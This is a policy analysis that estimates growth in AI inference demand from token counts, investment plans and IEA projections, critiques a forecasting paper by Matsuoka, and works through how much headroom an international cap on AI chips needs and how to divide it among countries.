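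The newest figure comes from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said on 28 October 2026 that the company's APIs, which developers' programs use to send requests to its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was up 40% in a quarter and more than fourfold in a year. Four quarters of 40% growth would give a factor of 3.8, so growth had hardly slowed. The number of people using Google's Gemini app grew far less over the same year, by a factor of about 1.5. It rose by 350 million to pass one billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

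Google chooses which of these numbers to release to investors who want to know whether its spending is paying off. The October figure equals about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month, less than half of the May total, because it leaves out Google's own products, so the two can't be combined into one series.

Even a forecaster who predicted token demand exactly could be far off on the number of chips needed, because a chip's output depends on how fully the operator loads it. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100 hardware ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on the load.

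### Investment plans

Companies' spending plans are closer to chips, but they look only a year or two ahead and don't separate training from inference. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, about three times as much as two years earlier, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports. For 2027 there are several outside estimates, each for a different group of firms:

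- The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, 60% more than in 2026. It had earlier forecast 50% growth, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
- S&P Global Ratings expects over $1.3 trillion from six companies, including SpaceX. Jiemian News' *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) adds that S&P sees them spending more cash than they generate until 2029.
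- Moody's expects over $1 trillion from six companies without SpaceX, up from over $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).

The stock of AI chips can grow much faster than spending on them. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if spending grows 60% (TrendForce's figure), it buys about 2.1 times as much new capacity as the year before. The stock tripled in 2025, which means two thirds of it arrived that year. Deliveries at 2.1 times that level add 1.4 times the existing stock, which then grows by a factor of 2.4. If spending grows 25% (Moody's figure) and the stock had grown 2.5-fold the year before, the factor is 2.0.

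Memory prices, which rose steeply in 2026, could make both factors lower than calculated. Meta cited component prices when it raised its spending forecast. If a dollar buys no more capacity in 2027 than in 2026, the factors fall to about 2.1 and 1.75.

Plans can also change quickly. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 forecast during the year. The five largest American spenders spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, more than double what they spent a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Yet none of the 180 technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. The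 two groups could both be right, because the fund managers were predicting what lenders and shareholders would tolerate, while the executives were predicting what their own firms would buy.

Long-term commitments are less solid than they look. Five firms have promised to spend over $3 trillion, but Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the total combines near-term purchases with leases of up to 30 years and includes items unrelated to data centers.

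### Electricity projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the projections that energy planners use most. It doesn't sell chips or models, so it has less at stake than the companies that do. In the base case of the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the world's data centers use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the 2024 level, with growth of around 15% a year. Three other cases, called Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds, vary the uptake of AI, the efficiency of hardware and software, and the severity of energy bottlenecks. Their projections for 2035 range from roughly 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, compared with 1,200 in the base case.

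The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raised the 2030 figure slightly, to 1,000 terawatt-hours, and reported that consumption grew 17% in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The chip stock tripled that year. Consumption grew much more slowly because most data centers still do ordinary computing and each new chip does more work per watt, so total electricity use is an imprecise guide to AI.

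The IEA's capacity figures are more useful. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that data centers now have about 120 gigawatts of capacity and that the IEA expects another 120 before 2030, about 75% of it for AI. If AI already uses 25 to 40 gigawatts, an assumption based on Epoch's power estimate for the chip stock in January 2026, adding AI's share of 90 gigawatts over four years would multiply its power capacity by 1.34 to 1.46 a year. Better chips have also raised OpenAI's computing capacity per gigawatt by about a third a year. If that rate held for all AI data centers, the IEA's projection implies that AI computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.0 a year.

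The IEA's 2030 figure is a forecast of what companies will manage to build. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* says near-term server shipments were a "key input" for it. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA also used satellite images to track 93 large AI sites for the 2026 edition. The agency says that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment "moderate our outlook", so users would presumably buy more without them.

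The IEA's forecast of another $4 trillion of data-center investment by 2030 is also hard to reconcile with companies' investment plans. If the forecast covers 2027 to 2030, and nine companies spend $1.5 trillion in 2027, investment over the remaining three years would average about $0.8 trillion a year. In that case, either spending falls by almost half after 2027 or the IEA's forecast is too low.

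### A model whose growth is an assumption

Scenario models cover the longest periods, and some of them contain little evidence. Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues (2025), in *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure*, project up to 100 times as many AI agents in 2036 as in 2026. They start with 25 billion connected devices, growing 5% a year, and assume the number of agents per device rises from 2 to 100. Together, these assumptions give about 81 times as many agents, or growth by a factor of 1.55 a year, nearly all of it from the assumed rise in agents per device.

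Negotiators can safely set this forecast aside. Its agents include small software services that might need hardly any chip time, so the number of agents is a poor measure of inference demand. Its traffic figures for 2026 also differ by a factor of at least 100. Several of its authors work for AMD, Ericsson and an industry research body, all of which have an interest in more infrastructure.

### How Matsuoka gets from tokens to capacity

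Matsuoka's paper deserves more attention because he states his assumptions and tries to correct the token counts. He works at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and measures capacity by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic speed. He mainly asks how fast token use has to grow for the owners of new data centers to earn back their money.

He assumes that capacity grows by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, a 2.6-fold increase over three years, and that the memory traffic needed per token falls by 30% a year as providers compress models and send simple requests to smaller ones. If token use doubles every year, required capacity grows 1.4-fold a year (2 × 0.7), or 2.7-fold over three years, and the chips stay busy. If token use grows only 1.5-fold a year, required capacity barely rises and the chips run at about 45% of their capacity by 2029. He puts the break-even growth in token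 use at about 2-fold a year. It would be 1.6-fold if efficiency improved by only 15% a year and 2.4-fold if it improved by 45%.

His assumed buildout looks too slow. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2 to 3 in 2026, and the investment plans for 2027 imply a factor of about 2, whereas he assumes 1.45. If capacity does grow by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, token use would have to grow by a factor of 2.9 to 4.3 a year to use it fully at his rate of efficiency improvement.

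Matsuoka takes a token growth factor of 4 to 7 from the trackers. He deducts 30–45% for efficiency, which leaves about 2.2 to 4.9, and rounds this to 2.5 to 5 as his estimate of how fast required capacity was growing in mid-2026. He then compares this estimate with his break-even band of 1.6 to 2.4. But that band is for token growth before any deduction for efficiency, so he deducts efficiency twice and makes demand look weaker than it is by his own figures.

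He then argues that the trackers exaggerate and that underlying demand grows by a factor of only 2 to 3 a year. This range replaces the 4 to 7 for token growth before efficiency gains, not the 2.5 to 5 for capacity growth. After the same 30–45% deduction, required capacity grows by a factor of 1.1 to 2.1 a year.

The table shows the growth in required capacity to 2030 in each of his four cases. He assumed the token and efficiency rates, and the last two columns follow from them.

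| Matsuoka's case | Token growth factor | Efficiency gain per year | Capacity growth at the start | Capacity growth in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6, falling to 2 | 30% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Base (Goldman's forecast) | 2.2 throughout | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Downside | 3, falling to 1.1 | 35% | 1.95 | 0.7 |
| Worst | 2.5, falling to 1.2 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A factor below 1 means that the world would need fewer chips than the year before. Matsuoka projects that required capacity would peak in 2028 in the downside case and in 2027 in the worst case. Over five rounds of revision, he raised the probability of a crash from 15% to 30%, then lowered it to 25%. He acknowledges that these are personal judgments.

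### Do his corrections hold?

Matsuoka lists five corrections, plus some further doubts, and concludes that 2 to 3 is "plausibly" right, but he doesn't estimate the size of each correction. Several of the corrections affect a data center's income much more than the number of chips in use, which is what a cap restricts.

One objection is that Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not anyone wants them, so its token count partly reflects product strategy. This is a fair point about willingness to pay, but the summaries still occupy chips that Google would buy without a cap. The API traffic is a rough test because developers choose to send it. It grew a little over fourfold in the year to autumn 2026, compared with nearly sevenfold for all of Google's tokens in the year to May. Leaving out the summaries therefore seems to reduce growth to about fourfold a year, well above Matsuoka's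 twofold to threefold.

He also points out that Chinese providers are selling tokens below cost in a price war, and that some of this use would vanish at normal prices. It probably would, but the chips will be in use for as long as the subsidies last. He also worries that companies are moving inference onto their own hardware, where cloud providers earn nothing from it. A cap on the world's stock of AI chips would count that hardware too, unless the agreement exempts small installations.

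His objection to OpenRouter's numbers is stronger. Some of its growth comes from customers who used to buy directly from model developers, and their switching doesn't add to total demand. Google's API could also be gaining customers from rivals, so even a factor of 4 may overstate the market's growth.

He is also right that agents waste tokens by re-reading the same text, which providers can mostly avoid. But he describes cutting wasted tokens as an efficiency gain, and he already takes off up to 45% for efficiency, so lowering token growth for this reason as well counts some of the same savings twice.

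The best-supported correction to these forecasts is for when growth was measured. Use of agents took off in early 2026, so growth rates from that spring may overstate later growth. Growth in Google's own series slowed from 49-fold to 6.7-fold to 4.7-fold. Matsuoka goes further and argues that companies switched from maximizing token use to minimizing it in the second quarter of 2026. He cites a UBS survey in which 60% of companies were holding back AI spending. On this view, every earlier forecast is an upper bound until two quarters of new data are in.

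One of those quarters has now passed, and Google's API traffic rose 40% in it. Matsuoka's warning sign for a crash is annual growth below 1.7 times for two quarters in a row. Growth of 40% a quarter is about 3.8 times a year, more than double that threshold. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Pichai said Google was working to add capacity to keep up, so limited supply may have held traffic down. The 40% figure covers only one quarter at one company.

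Matsuoka also recommends tracking demand in dollars, and growth does look slower by that measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue grew 103%, Microsoft's Azure 48% and Amazon's AWS 39%, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis on a German investor site. Weighted by size, the three grew by a factor of about 1.56. This figure includes a lot of ordinary computing, which lowers it, and rising chip rents, which raise it. It fits with required capacity growing more slowly than tokens, but doesn't show how much more slowly.

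He also sees a bearish sign in Meta starting to sell computing capacity and xAI leasing out an entire data center, which he thinks means both expect to need less. But Anthropic took the xAI site for about $1.25 billion a month, perhaps at a premium. Spare capacity going to another company at that price doesn't clearly show a change in total demand for chips.

Another weakness of the paper, which Matsuoka discloses, is that he used AI systems to help assess the prospects of the companies that sell them. He developed the models and drafts with Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to the critique of the trackers.

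With only the corrections that affect chips, token growth of about 3–4x a year seems more reasonable than 2–3x. Efficiency gains reduce that multiple by 30–45%, so required capacity grows about 1.7–2.8x a year. This estimate is also a judgment and could be far off, because nobody has measured how many customers switched providers or how much waste remains.

### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known miss is Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year. Revenue and usage had instead grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, as the French site Clubic reported.

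The eightfold error in annual growth had left Anthropic only about 1.7 times as large as planned when he said this, because the growth had lasted just a quarter. Over three months, growth at 80 times a year means tripling, while growth at the planned 10 times a year means a rise of 78%. Epoch AI wrote at the time that the pace was "almost certainly not sustainable", and growth did slow. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, close to the original plan.

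Measured in chips, the error was even smaller, because Anthropic's serving costs grew far more slowly than its revenue. The company still had to make up for it by renting expensive short-term capacity, which the world as a whole cannot do under a cap.

Other forecasts have risen slightly. TrendForce raised its growth rate for 2027 from 50% to 60%, and the IEA raised its 2030 figure by 6%. Neither revision would change the size of a cap much.

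### Forecasts that were too high or too early

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users months later than OpenAI had planned. If its user base was growing about as fast as Gemini's, a three-month delay would mean it had around 10% fewer users than planned. That shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty about how much each person uses it.

Adoption by businesses has also been slow. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose only from about 18% to 22% in eight months, or by a factor of about 1.35 a year. A forecast of chip demand based on the number of firms using AI would have been far too low, though anyone who expected most firms to use AI by now would have overestimated adoption. Growth in chip demand currently comes from heavy use by a minority of customers, so it is less certain to continue, because a few large customers can cut back at once.

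In an older case, forecasts of US data centers' electricity use were too high when they assumed constant efficiency. Use almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, raising fears of runaway growth, and at that pace it would have quadrupled by 2015. Growth slowed from about 2007 instead, according to the IEA, although demand for digital services was still booming. Work had moved from small server rooms to large, efficient data centers, and servers wasted less power when idle.

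The same could happen with AI chips, and essentially does in Matsuoka's downside case. There are two reasons to doubt a close repeat. Matsuoka notes that one large source of efficiency gains, compressing the results that models store in memory, is already close to its theoretical limit. And so far, users have tended to use the gains for larger models and longer reasoning. But people in 2005 could also have pointed to efficiency gains that growing use had offset.

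### How errors compound

A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in the stock. If a forecaster expects a factor of *f* a year and the true factor is *a*, then after *n* years

required stock ÷ forecast stock = (*a* ÷ *f*)ⁿ

The table assumes a forecast of doubling every year.

| True growth factor | Stock after 3 years, as a multiple of today's | Compared with forecast | Stock after 5 years, as a multiple of today's | Compared with forecast |
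|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.42 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 1.8 | 5.8 | 0.73 | 19 | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 11 | 1.3 | 52 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 2.0 | 98 | 3.1 |
| 3.0 | 27 | 3.4 | 243 | 7.6 |

If demand grows by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of the forecast 2.0, the difference is well within forecasters' disagreement about a single year. After five years, though, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the typical uncertainty in Epoch's count of today's chips. A more accurate count of today's chips would therefore help less than it seems to, because errors in the growth rate soon matter more.

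### The range the evidence supports

Even without a cap, people can't use more chips than factories have delivered. For about the next two years, supply forecasts can therefore serve as forecasts of the stock without a cap, as long as nearly all the chips are used. After that, factories have time to expand or cut back, so demand matters more.

| Evidence | Growth factor per year in AI capacity | Period |
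|---|---|---|
| Growth of the chip stock (estimated) | 2.5 to 3 | 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Investment plans, converted | 1.75 to 2.4 | 2027 |
| IEA capacity projection, converted | 1.8 to 2.0 | to 2030 |
| Token trackers less efficiency, uncorrected | 2.2 to 4.9 | mid-2026 |
| Token trackers, with the corrections that affect chips | 1.7 to 2.8 | mid-2026 |
| Matsuoka's corrected range less efficiency | 1.1 to 2.1 | mid-2026 |
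| Goldman's token forecast less efficiency | 1.2 to 1.5 | 2026 to 2030 |

A reasonable working range for growth is 1.5× to 3× a year, with 2× as a round central value. The top of the range would require the pace of 2025 to continue. OpenAI has been growing about 4× a year, but it and Anthropic together held only about 15–20% of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled while everyone else doubled, the total would grow 2.4×. The bottom of the range is roughly Goldman's forecast combined with steady gains in efficiency. The range excludes a crash like Matsuoka's, in which demand for chips peaks and then falls.

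The range applies to inference only if inference keeps a roughly constant share of all chips. This is also an assumption, since the inference share rose at OpenAI in 2025 and fell at Anthropic in 2026.

There is perhaps a four in five chance that growth in 2027 falls within the range, because companies have committed much of the money and buyers have already reserved almost all of the AI memory for that year and the next. The chance is much lower for the five-year average, perhaps not much better than even, because that will depend on whether the spending pays off and how far efficiency improves, and forecasters have little record of getting either right.

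## How to calculate the headroom a cap needs

Headroom is the amount by which a cap exceeds the stock of chips installed when the parties agree on the cap, stated as a multiple of that stock. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the cap is 40 million, the headroom is 20 million, or 1 times the stock. Negotiators could also use the word for room above expected demand, a reserve that covers busy hours and broken chips, or the room taken up by chips that buyers have already ordered or are replacing. All three affect how much headroom a cap needs, but each enters the calculation in a different place.

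### Room above expected demand

Suppose forecasters expect the world to need 104 million H100-equivalents in three years, and governments set the cap at 120 million. The cap exceeds expected demand by only 16 million, or 15%, even though the headroom is 5 times the 20 million installed today. In the worked example below, that 15% margin covers a growth factor of up to 2.1 a year, compared with the expected 2.0.

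Even today's headroom is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all capacity at the end of 2025, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate ranges from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending mostly on how much text the model has to read per request. Demand at current prices could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Taken at face value, these ranges mean the chips could serve anywhere from an eighth of demand to a hundred times demand. The extremes don't really belong together, since long requests both raise the demand for chips and lower their output, but a cap set relative to demand would still depend on estimates this uncertain. The installed stock of chips is known much more precisely, to within a factor of about 1.5.

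### A reserve for peaks and failures

Providers need spare chips for short surges in demand as well as for the busy hours of the day. *DualScale* (2026), a paper on serving language models with less energy, examines seven days of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud and finds large fluctuations over hours, minutes and seconds. Much of this variation is predictable. *WarmServe* (2025), which proposes loading models onto chips before requests arrive, predicts the peak number of simultaneous requests in each time window with an average accuracy of 92.7%, using only data from previous days and recent windows. Such predictions help an operator prepare for the peak, but someone must still own enough chips to serve it.

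Over 24 hours in February 2025, DeepSeek's service used 278 servers at the peak and about 227 on average, according to DeepSeek figures reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. It therefore needed 23% more servers at the peak than on average. At night, DeepSeek moves the idle servers to research and training. If an agreement stopped research and training, those chips would be idle at night, but DeepSeek would still need them during the day.

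An estimate needs an explicit margin if it starts from average use, such as one that multiplies users by tasks by tokens. An estimate that starts from installed chips already includes whatever spare capacity providers hold today, so adding 23% would count that capacity twice. It would still need a margin if providers will need more slack than they have now, which is plausible under a cap because a provider that runs short can't rent extra chips when everyone else is at the limit too.

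Providers can handle some peaks in demand without adding chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has reduced usage quotas in busy hours and rewarded customers for working at other times. Time zones also spread out demand, since evening in Shanghai is morning in New York, so a shared world stock of chips needs a smaller reserve than separate national stocks that each serve only their own citizens.

### Chips on order and chips being replaced

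Chips that buyers have ordered or received but not yet switched on use up headroom, even though they don't add to what users need. How much they use depends on what counts as "installed". By Epoch AI's estimates, 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it took weeks.

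If an agreement had set the cap at twice the number of chips running on that date, with 16 million running, the cap would have been 32 million. The 4 million chips in warehouses and half-finished buildings would have taken a quarter of the headroom on the first day. With 12 million running, the cap would have been 24 million, and the 8 million uninstalled chips would have taken two thirds of the headroom. Counting chips from delivery avoids this problem and is easier to check against sales records.

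Orders for future delivery are a larger problem. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Deliveries of all AI chips came to roughly 13.5 million in 2025. If they grow 2.5-fold the following year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2024, about 34 million more will arrive. With a stock of 20 million, governments would then need a cap of at least 54 million to honor a year of orders, regardless of how many chips users needed. A cap of 40 million would mean canceling orders for 14 million chips or retiring that many older ones.

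Replacement needs less headroom. If owners keep a steady stock of 20 million chips and each chip lasts five years, they replace 4 million a year. If they install each new chip three months before removing the old one, the overlap is 1 million chips at any time, or 5% of the stock. With a three-week overlap, it is about 1%. An agreement could allow for this by giving owners a grace period instead of raising the cap.

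### The formula

Let *I* be the chips that run inference today and *R* the chips that other permitted uses need, both in H100-equivalents. Chips needed for inference grow by a factor *g* a year, after efficiency gains, and *m* is the reserve margin. Then

stock needed after *t* years = (*I* × *g*ᵗ + *R*) × (1 + *m*)

headroom needed = (stock needed ÷ stock installed) − 1

Only inference grows in this formula. *R* covers training and research, including the inference used in them, and is held constant on the policy assumption that the agreement freezes chip use for AI development at its present level. If governments wanted development to grow as well, they would have to give *R* its own growth factor.

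The factor *g* is lower than the growth in tokens, partly because newer chips produce more tokens per H100-equivalent. For example, their memory has improved faster than the arithmetic performance that the unit measures. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each H100-equivalent could, on average, do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If agents' token use grows fourfold in a year, the number of H100-equivalents they need grows about 2.2-fold (4 ÷ 1.8).

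If token demand grows faster, *g* is much higher. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year, which would make *g* about 5.6, but it calls the proxies it used imperfect. This estimate is probably too high. Google's token count, one of the proxies, grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, which gives a *g* of 3.7, and its growth has slowed since. Neither value of *g* accounts for better software or smaller models. If those save another 30% per token, the values fall to 3.9 and 2.6.

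### The worked example

The example starts from the stock of March 2026 and uses round numbers.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | 20 million H100-equivalents | Estimate, rounded |
| Inference (*I*) | 12 million | Assumed |
| Other uses (*R*) | 8 million, constant | Assumed |
| Growth in chips needed for inference (*g*) | 2, 3 or 5 a year | 2 and 3 are the middle and top of the range that the evidence supports; 5 is a stress test |
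| Reserve margin (*m*) | 0 | Assumed, because installed chips include today's spare capacity |

An inference share of 60% is on the high side of what companies report. Deloitte predicted that inference would take about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. The share is lower at individual developers. Epoch AI found that it was half at OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic's share that year was 40%, with about $2.7 billion spent on computing for inference and $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. The same comparison gives 21% for MiniMax and 5% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. But developers do most of the world's training, so the share across all chips should be higher than theirs, and 60% is a defensible guess.

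With these inputs, the need after three years at *g* = 2 is 12 × 8 + 8 = 104 million. The table gives the other results.

| | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock needed after 1 year (million) | 32 | 44 | 68 |
| Stock needed after 2 years (million) | 56 | 116 | 308 |
| Stock needed after 3 years (million) | 104 | 332 | 1,508 |
| Headroom needed for 3 years (multiple of the stock) | 4.2 | 15.6 | 74.4 |
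| Months until need reaches a cap of 40 million | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Months that the existing 20 million last if other uses stop | 9 | 6 | 4 |

To find how long a cap lasts, solve the formula for *t*. With no margin,

*t* = log((cap − *R*) ÷ *I*) ÷ log(*g*)

A cap of 40 million H100-equivalents, twice the current stock, leaves 32 million for inference after other uses take 8 million. That is 2.67 times what inference uses now. At the central growth rate, a doubling every year, inference would reach that limit in about 17 months. Raising the cap to 80 million would extend the time to 31 months, only 14 months more.

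Meeting demand at *g* = 5 would take 1,508 million chips, more than anyone could build in the time. If deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their 2025 level, the stock reaches about 350 million after three years, before retirements, so the 332 million needed at *g* = 3 would be just about achievable. At *g* = 5, chip production would limit use long before a cap of 1,508 million did, so the cap would have practically no effect. The largest cap worth discussing for any date is roughly the number of chips that factories could deliver by then.

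The example's stock is also out of date. The world is expected to have 40 to 49 million H100-equivalents by the end of December 2026, so a cap of 40 million signed then would be at or below the existing stock and leave no headroom. If the uses divide in the same proportions, every quantity in the example scales with the stock. Starting from 40 million, the world needs 208 million after three years of doubling, and a cap of 80 million, twice that stock, lasts the same 17 months. Because the multiples stay valid longer than the totals, negotiators have good reason to agree on a multiple first and count the chips just before signing.

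### What stopping other uses would free

The last row of the main table assumes that the agreement stops all other uses and that their 8 million chips are used for inference instead. Inference can then grow from 12 million chips to 20 million without any new chips, which takes about nine months at *g* = 2. Under a cap of 40 million, the freed chips extend the time until demand reaches the cap from 17 months to 21.

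Nine months is a small gain from stopping all AI training and research. Banning only final training runs, which produce the models companies release, would free far fewer chips. These runs account for a small share of research and development spending on computing at all three companies that Epoch AI compared. Most of the rest pays for experiments and other development work. If we assume that final runs occupy a tenth of the 8 million chips, banning them would free 800,000 chips, which growing inference would absorb in about five weeks at *g* = 2.

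Freed chips are also less certain to be useful than new ones. Some sit in clusters built for training, and owners may keep others idle in the hope that the ban ends. An agreement that relies on conversion should probably count on less than the full 8 million.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 104 million needed after three years at *g* = 2 and changes one input at a time. The range for the inference share covers roughly what is consistent with the public data, and the growth factors are the bottom and top of the supported range. The margins and horizons are illustrative.

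| Input varied | Low value | Stock needed (million) | High value | Stock needed (million) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference share of the stock | 20% | 48 | 80% | 132 | 2.8 |
| Growth factor per year | 1.5 | 48.5 | 3 | 332 | 6.8 |
| Reserve margin | 0 | 104 | 25% | 130 | 1.25 |
| Horizon | 1 year | 32 | 5 years | 392 | 12 |

The horizon has the widest effect, but negotiators choose it. Of the inputs they can't choose, growth matters most by far, both because its range is wide and because the need is more sensitive to it. Raising the growth factor by a tenth, from 2 to 2.2, raises the need by 31%. Lengthening the horizon by a tenth adds 21%, and raising the inference share by a tenth adds 8%.

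Errors in the growth forecast compound, so they matter much less for a cap that lasts only a short time. After one year, the need at a growth factor of 3 is 1.7 times the need at 1.5, and after five years it is about 30 times. A government that can't improve its growth forecast can still reduce the damage from a bad one by setting the cap for a shorter period, or by agreeing in advance that it will rise.

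If other uses stay constant, the inference share deserves less effort than the growth rate. Moving the share from 20% to 80%, a range that covers nearly every plausible estimate, changes the answer by less than moving the annual growth factor from 1.5 to 2.5 does (195 million). The assumption that other uses stay constant matters more when the inference share is low. If they also double every year, the need after three years is 160 million whatever the inference share, because everything grows at the same rate.

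The margin hardly matters over three years, because at *g* = 2 a 25% margin covers only about four months of growth. It would matter if inference had stopped growing and providers were staying at the limit.

### Dividing a world cap among countries

A cap large enough for the world can still be too small for a particular country. This could happen if the example's cap of 104 million, which covers three years of doubling, were divided between the United States, China and everyone else.

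The simplest rule is to divide the cap among countries in proportion to their present stock of chips. By Epoch AI's count from customs records, 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The alternatives are to divide the cap by population or by economic output, and the table gives approximate shares for both. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China has 17%. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of the world's output and China produces 17%. Adjusted for lower prices in China, those output shares are roughly 15% and 20%.

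| Rule | US share | Chinese share | US allowance (million) | Chinese allowance (million) | Everyone else (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present stock, by location | 72% | 10% | 75 | 10 | 19 |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 4 | 18 | 82 |
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 27 | 18 | 59 |
| Output adjusted for prices | 15% | 20% | 16 | 21 | 68 |

On the same shares, the United States now holds about 14.4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. Dividing the cap by population would require the United States to shut down about 10 million, which no American government would accept. Dividing it by GDP at market exchange rates would give the United States 27 million. If inference takes 60% of the American stock and doubles every year, the United States would fill that allowance in about 16 months, although the world total was meant to last every country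 three years. China would take nearly four years to fill its own allowance.

Dividing the cap in proportion to present chip stocks gives each country the same 36 months. China can object that its share is small partly because of American export controls, and that by signing a treaty on this basis it would agree to make their effect permanent.

Sources also disagree about the present stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. China would have to declare those chips to claim a share for them. Counting chips by owner instead of location, and leaving out smuggled ones, gives China about 5% of the world's stock. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a proposal for mid-sized countries to build AI together, charts 1,079,000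 H100-equivalents for the United States and 231,000 for China in October 2025. Its totals are far too low to cover the world's stock, but if the ratio between the two countries is right and the American share is 72%, China has about 15%. China's part of the 104 million would then be between 5 and 16 million, depending on the source.

For other rich countries, the worst available rule is to divide the cap by present stock. In the same chart, the six G7 members other than the United States together have 79,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the American figure, though their combined economies are roughly as large as China's. They would do better under any rule based on economic output.

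A compromise is to let every country keep what it has, so that nobody has to switch anything off, and divide only the headroom. Of the 104 million, 20 million are already installed, which leaves 84 million to divide. If governments divide those by population, the United States ends up with a total of about 18 million and China with 16 million. If they divide by output at market rates, the United States ends up with 36 million and China still has 16 million, because its shares of population and output are about equal. This seems the most promising of the simple rules, though the United States would still reach its limit well before China.

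China might not be able to fill its allowance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. As long as export controls stay in place, an allowance of 16 million would go mostly unused, and Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for access to chips as well as the right to hold them.

National shares matter less if users can buy inference across borders. Much of the American stock already serves people elsewhere, so an allowance sized to American users would be too small for the current workload. Countries could also sell unused allowances to each other. A generous share for China would then partly be a way for American companies that need more chips to pay China, and the world's chips could stay in use under quite different national divisions. But a government that worries about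 being cut off will want the chips on its own territory, so its national share will still matter most to it.

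## What happens when the cap is set too low

A cap binds when companies would buy more chips than it allows. In the worked example, a cap of 40 million H100-equivalents binds after about 17 months if inference demand doubles every year. The shortfall is the capacity that users would buy at the uncapped price but can't.

If the cap is too low, either higher prices or rationing will leave some customers without chips, and rationing often comes first. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that companies renting out chips on demand keep their prices fixed for long periods and raise them only when every chip is in use. Until prices rise, late customers can't rent any chips, however much they would pay.

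Whether chips are allocated by price or by lottery affects how much a shortfall costs. Suppose three customers each want a chip for an hour, which costs $2 to provide. A drug company would pay up to $20, a software firm $8 and a maker of joke videos $3. If the cap leaves only one chip and it goes to the highest bidder, the drug company gets it. The other two lose a combined $7, the most they would have paid minus the cost of providing their hours. If a lottery decides, the average combined loss is about $17.

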